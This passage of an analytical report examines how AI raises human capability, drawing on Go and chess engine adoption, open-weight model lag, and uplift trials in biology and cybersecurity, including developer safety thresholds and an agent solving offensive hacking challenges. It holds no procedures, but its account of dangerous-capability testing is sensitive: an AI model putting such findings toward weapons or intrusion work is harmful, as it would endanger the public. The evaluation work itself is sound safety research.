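If players used *N* patterns equally often, each would have a share of 1/*N*, and H would also be 1/*N*. H rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, which is equivalent to a fall from 200 equally common patterns to 20. Players could have used more than 20 patterns, because squaring gives the largest shares extra weight. One pattern with a share of 18.7% adds 0.035 to H by itself.

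Choi and colleagues argue that the new patterns are better because they leave the two players with more equal chances. But a program calculated those chances, so the result partly shows that players now agree with programs.

The strongest professionals changed their openings most. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the opening patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same patterns made up only 4.0% and 2.5%. The researchers conclude that AI helped top players create more new knowledge because they can better work out why a program prefers a move.

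Their data show who used the new patterns, though, not who discovered them. A professional who copies a sequence from a program looks the same in the data as one who found a new sequence with its help. Competition might also explain the difference, since the best players often face opponents who know the latest openings and can punish anyone who doesn't.

Using more of the programs' patterns did not lead to more improvement. In their study of move quality, Choi and colleagues found that the weakest professionals gained slightly more than the strongest. A weaker player could have gained a lot by making fewer poor moves, without adopting the programs' patterns.

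Players also began spending less time on these opening patterns and more on the later stages, where games diverge and preparation is less useful. The extra thinking time could slightly improve their middle game even if their judgement stayed the same.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The closest present-day equivalent to Leela is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers it learned in training). Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Closed models such as Claude stay on computers their developers control, but the public can still use many of them. The open-weight lag is therefore often the wait for a copy outside the developer's control, rather than for any access at all.

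*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. None had by 3 December, so the lag had reached 93 days.

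Several other groups have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, advocates open models.

Two groups looked at hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and Epoch AI published Barry's analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in October. An undated LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

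| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
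| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune a model to perform well on tests they can see, and some of the questions may end up in its training data. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models it tested, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

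These figures don't show that the lag is steadily shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025, shorter than the average for early 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and later narrowed. But closed models made large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them.

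A lag in months also doesn't show how much less capable the open models are. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, then

closed models' task length ÷ open models' task length = 2^(*L*/*D*)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models lag 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). If the best open model can handle a task that takes a person seven hours, the best closed model can handle one that takes about 12. If closed models doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.8. The gap in ability could therefore widen even if the lag in months stayed the same.

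The largest downloadable models need expensive servers, so people can't simply run them at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the best models within a year. People can also pay a company to run a larger open model, often cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though the cheaper model did not get as far.

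### Will people or machines set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They still expect large effects and call advanced AI a transformative technology. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet.

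Kapoor and colleagues distinguish their position from the belief that superintelligent AI will remove every obstacle to its use, which they associate with many heads of AI companies. Some of those executives predict that a century of progress will take only a few years. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the essay to announce a new research organisation that will study such obstacles, so it presents their views and offers little new evidence.

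The history of Go gives some support to people who expect rapid change, but mainly on the first of the four steps, what machines can do. Choi and colleagues report that before the 2016 match, Lee Sedol and other experts expected him to win all five games. AlphaGo's developers wrote that people had thought a computer victory was at least a decade away. The short open-weight lag suggests that the second step, access, is now quick too.

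Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on the later steps. Someone can underestimate how quickly models will improve and still be right that businesses will take years to reorganise around them.

Games provide mixed evidence on how quickly people start to use a new machine. Go professionals started quickly, but this is weak evidence against Kapoor and colleagues, because a professional can decide alone how to study, the programs were free, and a better opening might help win the next tournament. A hospital or a bank has to check the machine's work, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Choi and colleagues caution that many industries require skills that Go does not, such as dealing with regulations and customers.

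The delays in chess fit the view of Kapoor and colleagues better. A trade embargo kept machines from Soviet players for years after they were on sale elsewhere, and custom kept engines out of a major broadcast when viewers already had them at home. Analysis was free on Lichess, yet most players in Riedl and Bogert's study had none of the sampled games analysed. Still, nothing in the game record closely resembles a large company changing how it works, so it can't show how long that will take. Surveys of firms could provide better evidence. If the share reporting an effect on profits rises soon after models improve, organisational change is less of an obstacle than Kapoor and colleagues think.

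### Why skill takes longer than access

The results for Go professionals let us estimate how much of the total delay came after players had access. Choi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the improvement in opening moves after Leela's release. Players were about 0.15 percentage points per move ahead of the old trend in the first full quarter, and about 1.3 points ahead by the end of 2019. According to this line, they had made half of the measured gain by mid-2018.

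That was about 27 months after AlphaGo's victory. Players spent the first 11 months waiting for a program and the other 16 adopting and learning from it. If DeepMind had released AlphaGo on the day of the match, players might still have needed more than a year to improve that much. Their openings were still getting better when the data ended, so reaching half of the eventual gain may have taken longer.

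Openings were probably the easiest part of the game to learn from a program, and these learners were professionals with strong reasons to study. In the middle game, where memorised patterns are less useful, they had shown little sign of improvement by early 2020, three years after Leela's release.

One reason for the delay is that players can memorise a program's moves before they understand them. Anicker quotes commentary from the 2024 world chess championship on the gap between players' computer preparation and their own understanding: "the disconnect is terrible". Players may repeat a program's moves perfectly and then go wrong soon after an opponent leaves the line they prepared. Some opponents deliberately choose a slightly inferior move for this reason.

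Chess and Go players have to close that gap because they compete without help. Many workers don't, because they can ask a chatbot again the next day if their employers allow it. That gives them less reason to learn to do the task themselves, and the experiments on retained skill suggest that easy access to answers can hinder learning. Assisted performance could therefore spread through a workforce as quickly as people take up AI, while retained skill stays the same or declines.

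A forecaster needs the access lag and the use lag to predict when many people will be able to do something with AI's help, and also the skill lag to predict when they will be able to do it alone. The skill lag can't be estimated from the open-weight lag. It may be short for a simple rule and much longer for anything that takes judgement.

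## What have uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity found?

AI greatly improves novices' results on biology tasks done at a computer, but the largest laboratory trial found no significant improvement in how many novices completed the work. In a cybersecurity trial with 2025 chatbots, most gains were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, but by April 2026 AI agents could complete the same challenges with little human help. All these results concern performance with AI, so unlike tournament games, they provide no evidence about what people could do later without it.

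### From a trial to a decision

Developers and governments run uplift trials because a model's test scores don't show what a person can do with it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But it was still unclear whether a novice with o3 could do laboratory work they couldn't do before.

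A typical trial has four steps:

1. Recruit people who resemble the users of concern, such as students with little laboratory experience.
2. Randomly give some of them AI and the internet, and the rest the internet alone.
3. Set everyone the same task, and have assessors score the results without knowing who had AI.
4. Compare the results with a threshold in a safety framework, which is a developer's policy on the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability.

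OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its CB-2 threshold covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. None of these definitions contains a number, so the developer has to decide how large a difference in a trial counts as "meaningful" or "significant".

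### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of this kind, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran for the research group Active Site. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer, or were short. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About half came from biological subjects, so not all were new to biology.

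Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They tried to teach themselves five tasks that together modeled the work needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions.

Everyone received four hours of general training in using AI before the random assignment. One group could then use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in every session, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the study ended, so most of the work relied on earlier models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

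| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers chose the first row in advance as the main test, and it shows no benefit from AI. The AI group's lead in growing cells is more promising, but chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time. Among regular attenders, the figure is 2.5%.

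So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

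The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. AI probably helped a little, and a very large benefit on the average task is unlikely.

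Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The models could explain how to grow cells, but they often made mistakes on a task involving DNA sequences. On that task, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question.

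The participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could analyse photographs. However, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no results for a comparison group, and the heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more determined.

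### Biology at a computer

The effect was much larger when novices worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Participants with AI access could consult several models throughout each task, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Some of them had tested language models before.

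Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in two groups. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, about three and a half times as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

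On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate their ability.

AI working alone often did better than novices who used it. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so novices may have lost marks by overruling the models' correct answers.

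AI didn't help on one test, in which all participants received the research paper they needed. Those without AI averaged 58.2% and those with it averaged 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. AI may be less useful once someone has found the right source. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the test's instructions, and models refused some requests, so this result is less reliable than the others.

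The study's results also depend heavily on a few people. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. Anything they learned from AI could have helped them on later questions without it, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

UK AISI found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) as people with only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. How much this raises the success rate depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 34%, more than triple, but if 40% had, it would be 76%, less than double.

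### Why laboratory gains may be smaller

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the trials by Hong and Zhang and their colleagues that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. An obvious reason is that laboratory work requires skills that are hard to put into words. Keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from a video, which would explain the high ratings for YouTube.

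The length of a trial could also matter. In an invented example, 20% of people with only the internet find a good plan in one afternoon, compared with 80% of people with AI. Given eight weeks, the internet group might reach 80% and the AI group 95%. The ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.2 even if both groups had equal hands-on skill. A short written trial may therefore measure how much sooner people find information with AI, while a long laboratory trial may measure what they can eventually do with that information.

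The trials also used different participants, tasks and scoring, so they can't show how much of the contrast comes from hands-on work. Researchers could test this by asking the same novices to write a plan and then carry out a safe version of it, and checking whether the people whose plans improved most with AI also did better in the laboratory.

The review suggests that people with some university biology could benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this when participants tried to grow cells, but the participants had too little laboratory experience overall for a good test of the idea.

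### Trials by AI developers

Developers often use smaller trials to help decide which safeguards a new model needs. According to Zhang and colleagues, a trial of weapons-related planning contributed to Anthropic's 2025 decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials, lists an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists two 2024 trials with earlier models that found no significant uplift.

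Anthropic ran a more detailed trial in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Throughout the trial, they had access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, mentions no training period for the participants. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

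| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol still had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

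In the table, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. This could be because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, but with only ten people in each group, it could also be chance.

The result did not settle Anthropic's decision. More than a dozen experts had also questioned the model about weapons development and rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it could save an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. It concluded that it could not be confident either way about CB-1, but applied the protections. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2. No expert had given it a 4, and in a second trial none of ten PhD-level biologists produced a harmful plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and likely to work.

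Anthropic had redefined the CB-2 threshold by the time it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The April definition covered "significant" help to capable groups, which Anthropic acknowledged could, if read literally, include any model that made them more productive. The June definition required a model to be able to replace the scarce experts those groups would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet the new definition, but called the judgement much less clear than before. It added filters to the public version, Claude Fable 5, to restrict advanced biology research.

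The strongest evidence that the model might meet the definition came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using AI and given 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

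That conclusion needs more evidence. If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured this.

The exercise addresses one weakness of the novice trials by having each biologist work with someone who already knew how to use AI well, so the teams did not have to learn this during the task. Anthropic also included an experienced AI user on each of the five teams in a trial of harmful planning, along with a biologist and an operational expert. All the teams' plans had critical gaps.

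OpenAI has also applied safeguards without waiting for proof from a trial. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model met its biology threshold, but treated it as "High" as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all three models in that family "High" for both biology and cybersecurity. The precaution makes sense if trials are too small to rule out serious uplift, but it means that a "High" rating is not evidence that novices have succeeded with a model's help.

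Some trials compare one model with another. In a November 2026 trial, the developer Reflection gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Participants did not know which model they had. This design helps a developer judge whether releasing a model would add to the help people can already get.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. It also acknowledges that a small sample and a significant outlier make it hard to detect a difference between the models. The trial had no group with only the internet, so it could not measure how much either model helped. If both groups wrote poor plans, that would be evidence that the models had not made novices capable of the task, but the models could still have improved the plans considerably.

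### Trials in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a similar trial on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, to work with or without AI. Participants attempted three simulated attacks on practice systems. Each attack was a series of challenges, and participants had eight hours for the harder ones. The AI groups used chatbots from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

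On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The estimated effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, so the larger gain for novices is only weak evidence that AI narrows the skill gap.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each series. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue, without making them much better at every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures could be due to chance, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, the novice figure would understate how much it sped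 up the others.

Safeguards also hindered people using AI. Half had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that 89.6% of their AI users gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. The results of these two trials therefore depend partly on the safeguards in place at the time, whereas Active Site and Anthropic removed filters or safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

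*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite pattern of who benefits, based on a three-day hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box. In the contest, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. But the contest was not a randomised trial, so weak teams that expected to struggle may have been more likely to turn to AI, and strong teams that had set up agents may have been unusually well prepared.

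### How quickly the results date

RAND's trial was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer as well as give advice. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

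Both the models and the way people used them had changed. A novice with a chatbot has to understand its advice and carry it out correctly, and can go wrong at either stage. An agent does most of this itself. The combined effect of better models and letting them act is what matters to someone who only wants the result, but the retest can't separate the two.

The retest included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete the challenges, which is plausible given how little guidance it needed. They also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target system, so some of the times and costs may be too low. No one was defending the practice systems, whereas real defenders could detect an attack and respond, perhaps with their own AI.

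Other evidence suggests that hacking ability was improving quickly. In February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the eight months between August 2025, when RAND's best chatbots were current, and April 2026 would make the tasks about three times as long:

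2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.3

The large biology trials by Active Site and by Scale AI and SecureBio also used models from 2025, and both were published only in February 2026. Tests without novice participants are much quicker. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the organisation used automated tests and its own experts to check a new model before its release. The model outperformed every earlier one on three of four knowledge tests, but models already scored highly on such tests when Active Site's novices struggled in the laboratory.

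An agent cannot take over hands-on laboratory work as easily as computer work, so the laboratory results may become outdated more slowly than the hacking results. Only new laboratory trials can show whether they are already outdated. Reflection is in the early stages of running such trials with more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of how laboratory skill affects the risk.

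## What do games teach about assessing dangerous uplift?

A trial that measures only whether the average novice succeeds more often with AI can miss much of what matters for safety. Evidence from games suggests several ways a small average effect could hide a serious one. No game study examined weapons or hacking, so these are inferences by analogy, and the trials in biology and cybersecurity can test only some of them.

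### Forgetting offers little protection

Chess students who could ask for the best move learned less than those who couldn't, but this offers little reassurance about misuse. Tournament players can't use an engine during a game, but someone trying to break into a network can use a chatbot throughout, so the relevant measure is how well they perform with its help.

Fan argues that much of the apparent disagreement about AI and skill comes from using evidence about assisted output to answer questions about learning, or the reverse. Safety assessors would make the same mistake if they took poor learning as evidence of low risk.

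Retained skill still matters when the AI becomes unavailable. A misuser who has learned little may be stuck if the developer closes their account halfway through a project. Poor retention therefore makes access controls more effective, but only for models that stay on the developer's computers, because nobody can take back an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

### A small average can hide large gains

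Suppose one participant in ten is determined enough to get real help from AI. AI raises those people's success rate from 20% to 50%, while everyone else stays at 20%. The rate for the whole group rises only to 23%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 2,900 people in each group, with and without AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the researchers could recruit only determined people, they would need fewer than 40 in each group.

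Evidence from games confirms that people use AI very unevenly. In Riedl and Bogert's Lichess study, the most common number of analysed games was zero, but one player had 49 of the first 50 analysed. The evidence doesn't show that determined people gain more because of AI, since the apparent benefit disappeared once Riedl and Bogert corrected for motivation. This suggests that keen players would have improved anyway.

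The largest laboratory trial provides little support either. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in how much AI helped people grow cells by reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier use of AI. Within the AI group, heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. None of these factors is a direct measure of determination.

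The AI group's lead in growing cells was somewhat larger among people who attended regularly, but participants knew their group when they decided whether to keep coming, so having AI may have influenced who stayed. The idea that a hidden group benefits from AI is plausible but unproven. It can also explain away any disappointing result, so before seeing the data, researchers should name the people they expect to benefit.

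### Small shifts matter more at high thresholds

If a dangerous task takes exceptional ability, a small rise in average ability can greatly increase the number of people who can do it. Suppose ability follows a bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the original average. The share of people above a threshold *t* is

share = 1 − Φ((*t* − *m*) / *s*)

where *m* is the new average, *s* is the new spread (originally 1) and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The table shows what happens when AI raises average ability by 0.3 standard deviations.

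| Effect of AI | Share above 1 | Share above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 0.135% |
| Everyone gains 0.3 | 24.2% | 0.347% |
| Average gains 0.3, spread narrows by 10% | 21.8% | 0.135% |
| Average gains 0.3, spread widens by 10% | 26.2% | 0.71% |

If everyone gains equally, the share above the higher threshold grows about 2.6 times, while the share above the lower one grows only about 1.5 times. In a population of a million, that means about 2,100 more people above the higher threshold and 83,000 more above the lower one. The smaller increase may be more worrying if a single success could cause a catastrophe.

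The last two rows show that this argument is fragile. If AI helps weaker people more and the spread of skill narrows by a tenth, the number of people above the higher threshold does not change, but if the spread widens by a tenth, that number grows fivefold. Go professionals drew closer together in skill after strong programs arrived, while stronger Lichess players who used analysis pulled further ahead, so games don't show which case to expect. The best chess players also seem to have gained little from neural-network engines, which gives reason to doubt that people near the top of any field would gain as much as everyone else.

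Researchers can't settle this by counting the exceptional people in a trial, because detecting a rise in their share from 0.135% to 0.347% would take about 8,400 participants in each group. If they scored everyone on a continuous scale, they would need about 175 per group to detect the underlying shift of 0.3 standard deviations, but they would then have to assume the shape of the distribution beyond the scores they observed.

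### Gains multiply across steps

A long procedure fails if any essential step fails. If it has *n* independent steps and a person succeeds at each with probability *p*, then

chance of completing it = *p*ⁿ

If a task has ten steps and each has a success rate of 0.8, the chance of completing it is about 11%. Raising the rate at each step to 0.9, an improvement of an eighth, triples that chance to 35%. A trial of any single step would therefore make AI look much less useful than it is.

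One step that remains very hard even with AI cancels most of this gain. If nine of the steps improve from 0.8 to 0.9 but the tenth has a 2% chance of success with or without AI, the completion rate rises from 0.27% to 0.77%. The ratio is still almost 3, but more than 99 people in 100 fail, and all of them fail if the tenth step is impossible.

The calculation also assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. In practice, the same careful people may do well throughout. In the extreme case, the same 80% of people would succeed at all ten steps without AI and the same 90% with it, so the benefit of AI would not multiply across steps.

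Retries also shrink the effect. With up to three independent attempts at each step, the person with the 0.8 success rate finishes 92% of the time, and the person with the 0.9 rate finishes 99% of the time. This holds only if people can tell when a step has failed and can repeat it.

The results from Hong and colleagues look like what a bottleneck would produce. People with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, yet no more of them completed all three core tasks. The one step where they weren't ahead was the last part of the DNA task, and the models often made mistakes with DNA sequences. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so chance could also have hidden a benefit. The trial left out the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, so it could not have found a bottleneck there.

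### When both sides improve

Chess ratings compare players with one another, so they barely moved even though players were probably getting harder to beat. Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that the same can happen with workers competing for promotion, companies competing for customers and students graded on a curve. To detect a shared improvement, researchers need an outcome that shows more than who did better, such as draws in chess.

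Hacking is also a contest, although Ben-Moshe and Genesove don't discuss it. Suppose attackers break into 20% of the companies they target. AI then makes them good enough to break into 60% of companies with last year's defences, but most companies also use AI to improve their defences, which brings the break-in rate at those companies back to 20%. Anyone counting break-ins there would see no sign of uplift, even though a company that kept its old defences would face three times the risk.

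A steady number of attacks is therefore weak evidence that AI has not helped attackers. But a large gain on a fixed test doesn't mean harm will rise, because the test leaves out what defenders have learned. An assessor needs the fixed test to measure uplift and the record of real attacks to measure harm. In biology, there is less reason to expect attackers and defenders to stay level, since defenders may not know they have an opponent until people fall ill.

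### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Games are weak evidence of how much good advice helps with physical work, and they probably lead us to overestimate it. A chess player who knows the best move can play it, but a novice who knows the next step in a laboratory may still contaminate the sample.

Players also find out quickly how they did, because a game ends within hours and an engine can mark every move. Someone working alone on an unfamiliar biological problem may not discover a mistake for weeks, if ever, and feeling confident is not good evidence of being right. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices who said they were 100% sure of an answer scored only about 45% with AI and 35% without it. Even the laboratory trial gave participants more feedback than someone working alone might get, because the organisers tested their samples and returned some of the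 results within a day.

The rules of a game are fixed and complete, which suits a machine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its test tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. But fixed rules also restrict the player. A chess player has to face the opponent across the board, while a hacker can try thousands of systems and attack the weakest. In that respect, games could make misuse look harder than it is.

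Finally, today's engines are so far above every human that a player almost never does worse by copying them. Chatbots have not been that reliable in biology. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 83% of the AI users tried to verify what the models told them. Doing so may have lowered their scores on the tests where the models did better alone, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

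This kind of advice is therefore more like the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005, when a person could still correct an engine, than like chess today. As models improve, it will become more like modern chess, where human judgement adds little.

### When an agent does the whole task

The argument so far has assumed that AI assists a person. If an agent can do the whole task, the user's skill has little effect on the result, and a novice is like a beginner who enters an engine's moves. The remaining differences between users are access to the agent, money to run it, the ability to get around its safeguards and the wish to do harm.

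The evaluator METR measures agents' progress by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. On METR's original chart, the length of task models could complete doubled every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year.

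METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

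Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor can add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

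A 50% success rate may or may not be enough for a misuser. An agent that had to complete three such tasks in a row would succeed one time in eight. If attempts took little effort and were independent, running five copies on each task would give a 97% chance of at least one success per task. But each failed attempt against a defended network could raise the alarm. METR says it can't accurately measure a horizon for 99% reliability, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

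Agents are weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

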